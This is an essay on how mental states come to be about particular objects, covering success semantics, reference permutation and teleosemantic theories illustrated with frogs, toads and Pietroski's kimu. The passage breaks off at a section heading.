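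This conclusion is easier to accept for horses and schmorses than for particular people. Suppose a man wakes on Twin Earth, unaware that he has left home, and remembers that his neighbour once lent him a ladder. He surely remembers something about the neighbour at home, since the replica next door never lent him anything. Dennett can agree if a person's embedding in the world includes the past. But then the man's history determines whom he remembers, and an interpreter who picks the replica is mistaken even if the man's behaviour never reveals it.

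Critics have also objected that Dennett makes belief depend on an interpreter, so that a machine could have beliefs for us but not for an engineer who can predict it without the intentional stance. Dennett replies that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is objective. He imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements could have placed the same order for 500 shares and had the same effect on the market. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett recalls that philosophers criticised his comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity, some because they thought centres of gravity were obviously fictional and others because they thought them obviously real.

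Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for using the stance that depends less on our choice. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers exactly this range of behaviour. If we say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some, we identify what these behaviours have in common, which the chemistry would not reveal. By this standard, the case for attributing beliefs to a simple thermostat is weak, because one mechanical explanation covers everything it does.

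These are good replies to the charge that beliefs exist only in an observer's interpretation. But they don't identify which object a belief is about, because the thermostats in flats 12 and 14 show the same pattern, and the unity Bennett describes is that of seeking food in general rather than a particular meal.

### Starting from simpler organisms

A thermostat gains nothing from a warm room, whereas a bacterium needs sugar to survive. Perhaps a living thing's states can therefore be about its surroundings without anyone interpreting them. This idea fits what Pamela Lyon called the biogenic approach to cognition, which Sims defends in *A Continuum of Intentionality*. Its proponents begin with what cognition does for an organism, such as helping it find food or avoid predators, and study bacteria and plants before working up to people. Those who take the opposite approach treat human capacities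 such as belief and reasoning as the standard and ask which other creatures meet it.

Fred Adams objects that the biogenic approach describes something other than cognition, since bacteria and plants only process sensory information. He illustrates the difference between sensing and thinking with a warming room. Anyone who senses the rising temperature also senses the rising average kinetic energy of the air molecules, because these are the same thing. But a person can *think* that the temperature is rising without thinking anything about molecules. Adams holds that cognition requires conceptual thoughts of this kind.

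Sims agrees that cognition requires aboutness but denies that aboutness requires concepts. He points out that cognitive scientists study plenty of behaviour that does not seem to involve concepts, such as a baseball outfielder catching a fly ball by moving so as to keep it steady in his field of view. He proposes a continuum from weak to strong intentionality, measured by how far into the future a state's content reaches. The weak end consists of inner processes directed at conditions that an organism is about to meet and must pursue or avoid to survive. The strong end consists of conceptual states that a creature can use "offline", when the things they are about are not affecting its senses. Content that guides behaviour over minutes is more complex than content that guides it over seconds, and Sims thinks the longer-range kind arises from the combined activity of the shorter-range kind.

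Brizio and Tirassa (2016) start from biology but do not accept that the difference is only one of degree. In *Biological Agency*, they distinguish species that have intentionality from species that do not, and they deny that every control system is a mind. They equate aboutness with conscious experience, so a thermostat is not even a minimal case of it. They do agree that an organism's own nature determines which parts of the world matter to it. Its way of life, rather than physics, makes certain arrangements of atoms food, threats or mates. This explains how things can have meaning for an organism without an outside interpreter, but food, threats and mates are again kinds of thing, not particular objects.

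Sims's continuum doesn't fill this gap, because how far ahead a state reaches is independent of whether it is about one particular object. The outfielder's adjustments reach only a few seconds ahead, yet they concern one particular ball. Someone who stores potatoes for next winter plans months ahead, but any sound potatoes will do. Greater reach makes singular content more useful, since a creature that plans for tomorrow may lose sight of something today and need to find it again. The cat at the mousehole would also need something like an offline state to have in mind the mouse it saw, but how long it is willing to wait doesn't make that state about that mouse.

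## A chicken that avoids a caterpillar

A purpose-only theorist can ask when the behaviour a state guides is useful, instead of how far ahead the state reaches. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with Moore, the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that refuses to eat a certain sort of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. We could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. Refusing a caterpillar is useful if it is poisonous, but wastes a meal if it is not. Ramsey suggested that the conditions in which behaviour is useful give it its content. On this view, if certain actions are useful if and only if *p*, they amount to a belief that *p*, and the belief is true if they are useful.

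Ramsey suggested this only for the chicken's kind of belief. When he turned to beliefs that people express in words, he assumed that each name means an object. He thought a student of logic has no more need to analyse this relation than a student of chess has to discuss the atoms in the chessmen. That may be reasonable in logic, but it leaves our question open. We don't need to answer it to explain the chicken's belief, because that belief is about a sort of caterpillar rather than any particular one.

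### Three actions and three beliefs

Jamie Whyte extended Ramsey's idea to all beliefs in 1990. On his theory, a belief and a desire together cause an action, and the belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees the action will fulfil the desire, whichever desire it is. Success now means getting what one wants, whether or not it is good for one. A smoker who reaches into his coat because he believes there are cigarettes in it succeeds if he finds them there.

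A single success may be luck. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, imagines someone who wrongly believes that the four o'clock train leaves at five, but catches it because his watch is an hour fast. The theory must therefore cover all the actions a belief could lead to. If this man told a friend with an accurate watch to come at five, the friend would miss the train.

An action also usually depends on several beliefs, so its success does not tell us what any one of them contributes. The standard answer is to compare actions. Suppose a man has three inner states, X, Y and Z, whose contents we don't know:

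- X and Y, with a wish to feed his guests, lead him to open the cupboard and carry what he finds into the garden. This works if there are biscuits in the cupboard and the guests are in the garden.
- X and Z, with a wish for tea and a biscuit, lead him to open the cupboard and switch on the kettle. This works if there are biscuits in the cupboard and water in the kettle.
- Y and Z, with a wish to give his guests tea, lead him to switch on the kettle and carry cups into the garden. This works if the guests are in the garden and there is water in the kettle.

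The two actions that involve X share one condition, that there are biscuits in the cupboard, so that is X's content. Similarly, Y's content is that the guests are in the garden, and Z's is that there is water in the kettle. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, compares the method to solving simultaneous equations. With this method, a purpose-only theorist can start from whole sets of beliefs and still work out the content of each. But X would be true whichever biscuits were in the cupboard.

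### What a desire is for

Whyte's formula explains the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires, so he also needs an account of what fulfils a desire. For certain basic desires, he proposed that the object is what makes the desire go away and also reinforces the behaviour that led to it. The second condition is needed because something can end a desire without fulfilling it. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* gives the example of a glass of sour milk, which can end a desire for food but won't encourage anyone to have another glass next time.

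Whyte saw that good imitation cherries might satisfy someone who wants real ones. He proposed asking what would still satisfy her however much her senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't say what counts as an improvement unless we already know what she wants. The proposal also helps little with the case of the woman who wants the key her late husband cut, since even with sharper senses she couldn't tell which of two perfectly matching keys he made.

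David Papineau's version begins with natural selection. In *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993), he notes that acting on a desire has many results, including some that nobody intended. He holds that the result that fulfils the desire is the one that led selection or learning to favour that desire.

Papineau explains beliefs after desires because beliefs have no characteristic results of their own. The same belief about the weather can lead one person to go out and another to stay in, depending on what they want. According to Papineau, the purpose of a belief is to help produce whatever results the accompanying desires are for, and its truth condition is the circumstance in which the actions it prompts would produce those results.

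This order helps Papineau with an awkward case. Selection may have disposed people to believe that they won't be hurt in a fight they can't avoid, because those who believe it don't flinch. If we read the belief's content directly from this benefit, the belief might count as true even when the person is about to be hurt. Papineau answers that preventing a flinch is a special purpose, distinct from the normal purpose of helping to satisfy desires. His character Cuthbert Coward wants above all to avoid a scratch. If the belief persuades Cuthbert to fight and he is wounded, the belief has served its special purpose, but he hasn't got what he wanted.

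Whyte complained that this makes selection redundant, because the explanation now needs only the satisfaction of desires. Papineau can reply that selection explains what satisfies a desire in the first place. But it is less clear that selection could explain a desire for one particular thing. Papineau's examples of human goals are warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, which are all general. Learning may attach a person to a particular object, but the reward comes only from what the object does.

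### Unforeseen obstacles

The best-known objection to success semantics is that an action can fail even if every belief behind it is true. Robert Brandom raised it in 1994, and Simon Blackburn later agreed. Suppose someone reaches for a glass of water that, unknown to her, is glued to the table. She fails to lift it, but she had no false belief about glue because she had never considered it. *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated* (Dokic and Engel 2004) discusses John Perry's similar objection that in very weak gravity the water might fly all over the drinker's face. We probably don't have a belief about gravity every time we pick up a glass.

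Whyte replied that anyone who acts also has a general belief that nothing will get in the way, and that this belief is false if the glass is glued down. Nanay objects to both ways of understanding this no-impediment belief. If it is meant to be a belief that we need in order to be motivated to act, we don't need it. We only need not to believe that there is an obstacle, and we often try things that we think may not work. If it is meant to be whatever belief would complete the guarantee of success, then true beliefs do guarantee success, but only because we have defined one of them that way.

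González de Prado Salas thinks the second half of the dilemma is too quick, because we could still compare several actions to find what an ordinary belief contributes to each. His own objection is that the comparison may never isolate that contribution. Suppose a cook believes that the water in her pot is boiling. If she puts pasta in it, she may fail because the pasta is rotten. Rotten pasta doesn't matter if she uses the water to calibrate a thermometer to 100°C, so comparing the two actions removes the condition that the pasta is fresh. But very low air pressure would make both fail, because it lowers the temperature at which water boils. A third action might remove the condition about pressure and leave another in place. The cook will base a limited number of actions on her belief, and an animal or a young child will base fewer, so some irrelevant condition may always remain.

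Dokic and Engel deny that we must consider the possible obstacles before we act. They argue that by raising a glass, a person comes to be in a position to know that it was not glued to the table, even if the thought never occurs to her. They call this implicit knowledge, and hold that successful action provides it about everything that could have prevented the success. But as González de Prado Salas points out, Whyte needs a false belief to explain why an action fails. A person whose glass didn't move has not learned that it was free, so implicit knowledge of this kind doesn't provide the false belief.

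One could also say that truth guarantees success only in normal circumstances, and use the organism's evolutionary history to define what is normal. This is sensible, but it replaces the purpose-only account with a teleosemantic one.

Peter Godfrey-Smith objected in 1996 that a theory like Whyte's ties content too closely to success to explain it. We often say that someone succeeded because she knew where things were. If having a true belief just means being in a state that leads to success, that explanation sounds like saying a pill sends people to sleep because it is a sleeping pill. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that we can use content to explain success, and that we need a success-linked theory to do so.

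The example of the man with the biscuits suggests how such an explanation might work. We can tell from his other actions that X is about biscuits in the cupboard. If he goes to the cupboard at midnight and finds something to eat, we can explain this by saying that X caused him to go there and that the cupboard contained biscuits. Neither fact is true by definition, even if the general connection between truth and success is.

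### The states that guide the hand

Nanay concludes that success semantics fails for beliefs but can work for the states that immediately guide action, which he calls pragmatic representations. To show that these are not beliefs, he describes people throwing a basketball while wearing goggles that shift everything they see to the left. They miss at first but become accurate with practice. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and have to relearn the throw. As they relearn it, neither their beliefs about the basket nor the way it looks to them changes, so something else must be changing. He thinks it is the state that guides the throw.

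Someone who reaches for an apple must represent where it is, how large it is and how heavy it is. If she represents these properties correctly, she is more likely to succeed, whatever else she has in mind. She could still fail, because the apple might explode when she touches it. On Nanay's account, the state's correctness condition is whatever makes the action it immediately guides more likely to succeed. That condition also makes the parts of the action more likely to succeed, so he specifies that the relevant action must not be part of a larger one whose success the state makes more likely in the same way.

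Nanay's idea avoids the demand for a guarantee, but González de Prado Salas argues that too many conditions raise the probability of success. When a frog in England shoots its tongue at a fly, it is more likely to succeed if the fly is somewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. If we choose the condition that raises the probability most, it will also exclude every gust of wind and falling leaf. In the thesis *Success Semantics* (2017), Shojaeenejad nevertheless uses Nanay's idea to defend Whyte, starting with whole sets of beliefs and asking what makes success more probable instead of what guarantees it.

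More important for us, these states leave out the identity of their object. In Nanay's example, Judy wants to slap Archibald Leach, who is also Cary Grant. Nanay accepts that the same state would guide her hand whichever name she had in mind. It represents the position and angle of the man's face and its distance from her hand, but not who he is, which Nanay leaves to her prior intentions and beliefs. This example, like Ortcutt's, involves one man with two names, but the same reasoning applies to two men. If a stand-in had taken Grant's place with his face at the same height and angle, the state would have guided the slap equally well.

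The natural explanation for why the state ascribes these properties to the face Judy sees, and not to another, is that light from that face is guiding her hand, much as the noise of one ship guides the torpedo. Nanay's formula doesn't include this causal connection, which lasts only while she is looking at Leach. She presumably had her grudge before he came into the room, so we still have to explain what made it a grudge against him.

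### Two tins, one of tuna

Even if success semantics gave the correct truth condition for every belief a person could have, it wouldn't settle what the parts of those beliefs refer to. Quine, in *Ontological Relativity* (1968), and Putnam, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), showed that we can change what names refer to and make compensating changes elsewhere, so that every sentence remains true in exactly the same circumstances. Putnam's example reinterprets "A cat is on a mat" so that, in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.

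In a simpler case, there are two tins on a shelf. The left one contains tuna and the right one contains peaches. Tess thinks of the left tin as "Castor" and the right tin as "Pollux". We can use "the left tin" and "the right tin" as our own labels for these two objects, whatever they contain and wherever they are.

On the ordinary interpretation, "Castor" refers to the left tin, "Pollux" refers to the right tin, and "has tuna" applies to a tin if it contains tuna. The swapped interpretation makes "Castor" refer to the right tin and "Pollux" to the left. To compensate, it makes "has tuna" apply to either tin if and only if the *other* tin contains tuna. In each of the four possible situations, the truth values in the last two columns are the same on both interpretations.

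| Tins that contain tuna | "Has tuna" applies to (ordinary) | "Has tuna" applies to (swapped) | "Castor has tuna" | "Pollux has tuna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Both | Both | True | True |
| Left only | Left | Right | True | False |
| Right only | Right | Left | False | True |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | False | False |

The second row shows how things actually are. On the swapped interpretation, "Castor" refers to the right tin, and the predicate applies to that tin because the other tin contains tuna. So "Castor has tuna" is true, as it is on the ordinary interpretation. In the third row, the other tin does not contain tuna, so the sentence is false on both interpretations.

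The method works for more complicated sentences too. Let *f* be a rule that exchanges the two tins and leaves everything else alone. If a name used to refer to an object *o*, it now refers to *f*(*o*). If a predicate used to apply to *o* in some situation, it now applies to *f*(*o*) in that situation. A name's new referent therefore satisfies the new predicate exactly when its old referent satisfied the old one. Similarly, if "is heavier than" used to hold between *o* and *p*, it now holds between *f*(*o*) and *f*(*p*). "Some tin has tuna" also keeps its truth condition, because the swap never changes how many tins satisfy "has tuna". The method works with any rule that pairs each object with exactly one object, with none left over.

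Suppose Tess wants tuna, thinks "Castor has tuna", and opens the left tin. On the ordinary interpretation, she believes of the left tin that it contains tuna. On the swapped one, she believes of the right tin that the other tin contains tuna. Both beliefs are true in the same situations, so both guarantee the success of the same actions. The simultaneous equations can't separate the two interpretations either, since they give the truth conditions of whole beliefs, and the swap leaves all of these unchanged.

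This argument may not apply to the chicken, because the chicken may have no inner names that it can combine with different predicates. But it does apply to Tess, and her case raises another difficulty. We granted that the truth of her belief depends on the left tin itself, but another tin of tuna in its place would have served her just as well, as the duplicate key did under the flowerpot.

### The object acted on

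A good reply for the purpose-only theorist is that Tess opened the left tin and never touched the right one. On this view, a belief is about whatever the action is done to, so the swapped interpretation must be wrong. Young (2012) similarly says in *Grounding Mental Content* that a belief can be the basis for an action only if it is about the object that the action targets. The reply is attractive because it appeals to which tin she opened, which is plainly a fact about use.

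Blackburn offers a more careful version, which González de Prado Salas quotes. A name refers to a thing if and only if actions based on states containing the name typically succeed, when they do, at least partly because of something about that thing. Tess's action succeeds because of what is in the left tin. We could say that it succeeds because the right tin is next to a tin of tuna, but this mentions the right tin for no reason. Blackburn's "because" therefore favours the ordinary interpretation. However, it may also count too many things as referents, since González de Prado Salas notes that a bird's success in catching an insect depends on the atmosphere too.

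The simple version of the reply goes wrong when someone acts on the wrong object. The woman who lifts her flowerpot uses the duplicate key, so her belief would be about the duplicate, and we could never say that she had mistaken it for the original. Saying that the belief is about the key she *meant* to use assumes what we wanted to explain. Blackburn's account does better, because the woman's earlier successes depended on the original key. But he counts possible actions as well as actual ones, and in many possible cases the duplicate would have opened the door. To exclude these cases, he has to give special weight to her actual past with the original key.

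Many beliefs are about things that nobody is acting on. One of Young's examples is the thought that one's mother should be in Switzerland by now. Suppose a man thinks this and goes to water his mother's plants. He is acting on the plants, not on his mother. Blackburn can point out that watering them was worth doing partly because she was away, and that her absence also explains the success of other things he might do, such as putting off their lunch. This seems right, but it makes his mother part of the explanation of his success rather than the object of his action.

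Judgments about the past are a harder case. Ramsey opened his paper with the judgment that Caesar was murdered, and we can't now act on Caesar. Suppose a student writes in an exam that Caesar was murdered and gets the mark she wanted. Her success depends directly on the examiner's notes, and on Caesar only because a chain of witnesses, writers and copyists connects his death with those notes. If the notes had contained the false claim that he died in bed, a student who wrote that would have got the mark. To bring Caesar into the explanation, Blackburn has to rely on the kind of causal chain that a representational theorist would use.

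Papineau asks how a belief that Lima is the capital of Peru can be about a city he has never seen. He could go there and act on the city, but a travel agent might send him to Lima, Ohio, by mistake. To decide whether the trip succeeded, we would need to know which city he wanted to visit. An astronomer can also have beliefs about a star that no signal from Earth will ever reach. She can confirm them by observing its light through a telescope, but she does nothing to the star. As Young observes, people also act on beliefs about things that do not exist.

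A defender might appeal to what the believer *would* do if the object were within reach. The student, for example, would presumably ask Caesar questions. But she would ask them of anyone she took for Caesar, just as Jones would greet anyone he took for his aunt, so we would still need to know what makes one of these people the one the belief is about.

### Causes and natural properties

Representational theorists add a causal constraint. Perhaps "Castor" refers to the left tin because Tess formed the name when she saw that tin and still uses the name to keep information she got from the tin. Similar causal chains lead back to Caesar, Lima and the distant star. In the flowerpot case, the chain leads back to the key in the drain, because that is the key the woman put under the pot.

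But causation is not enough by itself. Papineau points out that a plastic ice cream or a hologram can also cause someone to believe that there is an ice cream in front of her, and her belief is then false. Names raise a related problem, because the tin caused Tess to form her name for it, but so did the light in the kitchen and the shopkeeper who sold it to her. Use can help single out the tin, since her actions typically succeed because of something about the tin and not the shopkeeper. A theory that combines causation and use is more plausible than either part alone, but a purpose-only theorist can't accept it as it stands.

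Putnam argued that a causal constraint is "just more theory". If we add a sentence saying that "Castor" refers to the tin that caused Tess to use the name, we can reinterpret the words "refers" and "caused" as well, and the sentence will be true on the swapped interpretation too. David Lewis and others replied that this misunderstands the constraint, which requires that the tin actually caused Tess to use the name, not that a sentence about causation is true on our interpretation. This reply seems correct, since reinterpreting the word "stomach" doesn't change where we digest our food.

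Lewis's own solution, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), is that a correct interpretation assigns the more natural properties where it can. He held that some properties are more natural than others because the things that share them really resemble one another. Containing tuna is a more natural property than being paired with a tin that contains tuna, so "has tuna" should mean that a tin contains tuna. If "Castor has tuna" is true exactly when the left tin contains tuna, then "Castor" refers to the left tin.

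This result is elegant because it fixes the reference of the name without any causal link between Tess and the tin. But it assumes a truth condition that is already about the left tin in particular, rather than any tin that might have been in its place. Naturalness can't single out that tin, since one tin of tuna is no more natural than another. The woman's two keys are also equally natural, so if her belief was about the one in the drain, that must be because of her past dealings with that key.

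## A frog that snaps at a fly

The woman put her key under the flowerpot herself, but a frog that snaps at a passing fly has usually had no earlier contact with that fly. Teleosemantic theories appeal instead to the frog's ancestors, which snapped at other flies, to explain what the frog's inner state is about.

### What hearts are for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but natural selection favoured hearts only for the pumping. On the selected-effect theory of functions, which most teleosemantic theorists accept, pumping is therefore a function of hearts but thumping is not.

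The philosopher Larry Wright developed an early version of this idea in the 1970s. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the function of X is Z if and only if Z is a result of X's being there and X is there because it does Z. The first condition makes it hard to see how a heart too damaged to pump could still have the function of pumping. The second is too easy to meet. If a man grips a live electric pole and the current keeps him from letting go, his grip is there because it lets the current through, but that isn't what his grip is for. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dropped the first condition and required a history of selection. On their versions, a damaged heart keeps its function because of what earlier hearts did. Functions can also be lost, as penguins' flippers lost the function of flight. A frog formed by chance, with no ancestors, would have no functions.

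Functions allow for error, which causes alone do not. If a state represented whatever caused it, a frog that snapped at a pellet from an air gun would not be wrong. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, explains how teleosemantics excludes pellets from what the state represents. Pellets may sometimes have triggered the same state in ancestral frogs, but snapping at them presumably did not help those frogs leave descendants, whereas snapping at flies did. So the state is in error when it occurs without the condition that made it useful.

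### What sets off the strike

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues reported recordings from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve. They looked for the stimulus that made each fibre most active, and found that the local pattern of light usually mattered more than its intensity. One type of fibre responded best when a small dark object entered its part of the visual field, stopped, and then moved about intermittently. Active Archives' *A system for detecting an accessible bug* reproduces the passage where they say they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". Heeger's *Perception Lecture Notes* quotes their observation that a frog will starve to death surrounded by food that doesn't move.

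Later experiments measured which shapes toads respond to as prey. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) showed 20 common toads black shapes moving horizontally against a white background, 70 millimetres from their eyes. The starting shape was a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres. In one series, the experimenters lengthened it along its direction of movement, by up to ten times, so that it moved like a worm. In the other, they lengthened it at right angles to its movement and called the result an "antiworm". They counted how many times a minute each toad turned towards the shape, since turning is the first step in catching prey.

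The toads preferred a worm to the same stripe moving as an antiworm, and they turned less and less often as the antiworm got longer. Ewert and colleagues measured the preference by subtracting the average response to the antiworm from the average response to the worm, then dividing by the sum of the two. For example, a toad that turned 30 times a minute towards the worm and 10 times towards the antiworm would score 20/40, or 0.5. A toad that turned towards the worm but ignored the antiworm would score 1.

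They then compared this behaviour with the activity of six classes of neuron. The activity of all six had a correlation of 0.9 with the toads' responses to worms, but only one class, in a part of the midbrain called the optic tectum, also had a correlation of 0.9 for antiworms. The others ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Even in the best class, no neuron responded exclusively to one shape. In *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, Ewert therefore prefers the term "prey detectors" to "worm detectors", since beetles, woodlice and millipedes also move along the length of their bodies. He reports that electrical stimulation of this part of the tectum makes a toad start catching prey when none is there. Toads also show the preference soon after they stop being tadpoles, before they have caught anything, so any explanation of it by history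 must rely on the history of the species.

The trigger varies between species. In *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination*, toads and frogs chose between moving prey dummies and received real prey for each correct choice. After 40 trials each, all five toads were choosing green more often than expected by chance. The frogs still had no colour preference after 120 trials, because they mostly chose the darkest dummy.

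Frogs sometimes strike at things that are not good to eat. *Bombardiers and assassins* describes the first encounters of 20 frogs with bombardier beetles, which spray attackers. Fifteen frogs attacked, but ten gave up as soon as their tongues touched the beetle, and the other five took it into their mouths and spat it out. *An Unprecedented Role Reversal* reports that the larvae of another kind of beetle wave their antennae and jaws to attract amphibians, then eat them, and that the larvae won every encounter the researchers observed.

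### A dark speck, a fly or a meal

Philosophers usually discuss a simplified frog, in which a single inner state connects the sight of something small, dark and moving with a snap of the tongue. At least three candidates for this state's content are plausible: that there is something small, dark and moving, that there is a fly, or that there is frog food. Which candidate is correct determines when the frog is wrong.

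| What sets off the state | "Small, dark and moving" | "Fly" | "Frog food" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy fly | True | True | True |
| An edible beetle | True | False | True |
| A bombardier beetle | True | False | False |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | False | False | False |

Jerry Fodor argued in 1990 that we can't use functions to choose between such candidates. If all and only the small dark moving things in a frog's habitat are flies, then snapping at flies is exactly as adaptive as snapping at small dark moving things. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. A heart's pumping and thumping always occur together, but only the pumping caused hearts to spread. This is a good reply if the objection relies only on things occurring together. But Neander pointed out that several properties were causes in the frog's case. The look of the fly set off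 the snap, and its nutrients fed the frog.

She compared the frog to an antelope with a gene that changes the shape of its haemoglobin. The change lets the antelope absorb more oxygen, so it can live on higher ground, where it reaches richer pasture. Selection favoured the gene for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog detects small dark moving things in order to detect flies, and detects flies in order to get food. The indeterminacy problem is that a function seems to include every step in such a sequence, while we expect a state's content to be only one of them.

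Martínez, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, shows why adding up benefits doesn't settle what a detector detects. Suppose ninety flies and ten drifting seeds pass a frog, all of them small, dark and moving, and the frog snaps at every one. Each fly adds 10 units of fitness and each seed subtracts 2. If the frog has a fly detector, it has made ninety hits, which add 900, and ten false alarms, which subtract 20. If it has a detector of small dark moving things, it has made a hundred hits, which add 8.8 each on average, and no false alarms. The total is 880 either way, because we have only relabelled the same hundred snaps. Martínez's own example is a creature that eats peaches, and he proves the general result by weighting the value of each hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection by its probability.

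### Bacteria and a bar magnet

Other candidates lie along the path from the object to the state. Fred Dretske raised this problem in 1986 with ocean bacteria that live where there is little oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their part of the world is also downwards, into the sediment where they can survive. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die.

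On Dretske's theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating. One thing indicates another if, given the local conditions, the first never occurs without the second. A doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels pressed them. The bacteria that follow the bar magnet are making a mistake only if the function of their own magnets is to indicate low oxygen. If the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, their magnets worked perfectly, because the bar magnet's field was the local field. The bacteria's magnets indicated low oxygen by indicating the field, so selection favoured them for both.

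We may not mind leaving bacteria without a definite content. A similar causal chain leads to a frog's snap, as light from the fly reaches the retina and excites the cells behind it. But here we want to say that the frog's state is about something in the air, not a pattern on its retina.

Dretske suggested that a creature represents the distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because its state then has no fixed list of nearer causes to represent instead. Barry Loewer objected that the list becomes fixed when the creature dies. The requirement also seems too strong for young toads, which can presumably mistake a cardboard stripe for prey without having learned anything about prey. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition for having content at all.

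### What the snap needed

Millikan looks instead at what happens after the state occurs, and distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer, the system that uses it. The two are easiest to tell apart when animals communicate. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. These are good ways to avoid leopards, eagles and snakes respectively, and on this approach that is why the calls represent those predators. A call's content depends on the circumstances in which the hearers' behaviour helped them survive, whatever the caller noticed.

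In the frog, the consumer is the system that catches prey. This system helped ancestral frogs survive only when there was food where they snapped, so Millikan concludes that the state means that frog food is there. Her theory has an advantage over Dretske's because it doesn't require the state to have been a reliable sign of food, only to have been right often enough to make snapping worthwhile.

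The theory also gives an attractive answer to the problem of near causes, because patterns of light have never fed frogs. One objection is that frogs would not have caught flies without the light. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, replies on Millikan's behalf that we should assume the state has occurred and ask what else the consumer needed to succeed. It still needed a fly, but not the light.

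Stopping the content from including too much is harder. Oxygen and gravity were necessary too, but Millikan can exclude them because they don't vary with the frog's states. A frog has different states for prey in different places, and their conditions differ in where the prey is, not in whether there is oxygen. However, an infected fly or a nearby crow might kill the frog. Neander makes the same point about a male hoverfly chasing a mate. His pursuit contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile, survived to lay eggs and had fertile offspring. It seems absurd to say he misrepresents her if a bat is about to eat her.

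Papineau answers by including only what the consumer needs for its own specific task, which for the frog is catching flying insects. Bergman objects that we could equally call the task catching non-poisonous flying insects, since the frog has no other system for making sure that its prey is safe. The frogs that spat out the bombardier beetles complicate this objection, because they evidently had some way of rejecting bad prey after the tongue had caught it. But this won't protect a frog from every danger, since it can presumably swallow an infected fly without noticing.

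### What the eye responds to

Neander's own theory starts from the system that produces the state. She argues that a sensory system can have the function of responding to something, which means being caused by it to do something else. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It does not respond to nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. The response spread because small, dark, moving things were often nutritious, but on Neander's view this is a fact about the frog's evolution and not part of what the frog sees.

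This theory easily excludes infections and crows, because the frog's eyes don't respond to their absence. To exclude nearer causes, such as light, Neander adds a condition about means and ends. The visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse. So if selection favoured it for both responses, the content is the object. Bergman notes that several critics think this solution fails.

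If a toad approaches a waving beetle larva and the larva eats the toad, Neander's theory implies that the toad's visual state was accurate, since something small really was moving. This may seem to leave too little room for error, but Neander thinks it is the right result. The toad's eyes worked as they should, and she finds it strange to blame them for a misrepresentation when nothing has malfunctioned. People often make mistakes without malfunctioning, but she attributes this to learning and inference. A damaged frog that snaps at its own leg does misrepresent it, because the leg is not small.

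Schulte's *How Frogs See the World* (2012) proposes to decide such questions by empirical test rather than intuition. Schulte and Neander both argue that benefit-based theories like Millikan's fit badly with mainstream vision science, which holds that a visual system represents an object's visible surface before anything hidden behind it. A theory that makes *food* the only content of the frog's visual state leaves out this first stage. I find this argument persuasive about the early stages of vision, but it leaves open whether some later state, closer to the snap, represents food. Ewert's terms don't decide the matter either, because he calls the tectal neurons prey detectors but defines prey by the ratio of a thing's length to its width as it moves.

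### Creatures that love red

Both accounts of the frog concern the thing it snaps at, but in Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu (1992), what benefits a creature differs from what it seems to be after.

The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. They enjoy this, and every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu that climb the hill avoid them. The kimu's ancestors benefited from the absence of snorf rather than the presence of red, so on Millikan's theory B means something like "fewer snorf this way", and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski, however, thinks it is obvious that B represents red and that the kimu like looking at red things.

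Pietroski adds a test. If we plant a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk towards it. A kimu alive today may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it.

Millikan accepts that B represents fewer snorf. She says we must distinguish the property a state represents from the property that causes it, because otherwise no animal could represent anything it can't directly sense. She argues that a tortoise can surely think there is food in a certain direction, although it can't see that the food is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends the same conclusion because it makes better sense of what the kimu do, since avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to look at the sunrise.

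Price's argument seems weak to me. Plenty of people climb hills to look at sunrises, and her interpretation makes it hard to explain why a kimu would walk up to a flag surrounded by snorf. She would have to say that the kimu mistakenly believes there are few snorf there, and keeps believing it even when it sees them all around the flag.

Millikan's argument is better, but the tortoise may differ from the kimu. A tortoise that bites into something inedible can presumably stop eating it, as the frogs stopped attacking the bombardier beetles. Something in these animals responds to whether they have found food, even if their eyes do not. In Pietroski's story, nothing in the kimu responds to whether they have escaped the snorf. So we can say that the frog is after food without saying that the kimu are after safety. On this view, a benefit is plausibly part of the content only if it affects what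 the animal does.

On Neander's theory, B represents red, which is the result Pietroski wants. Selection favoured the kimu's mechanism for responding to red, and the mechanism never responded to the absence of snorfs. What B is about depends on what causes it, even though the kimu have B because of its benefit.

### Combining the candidates or keeping them all

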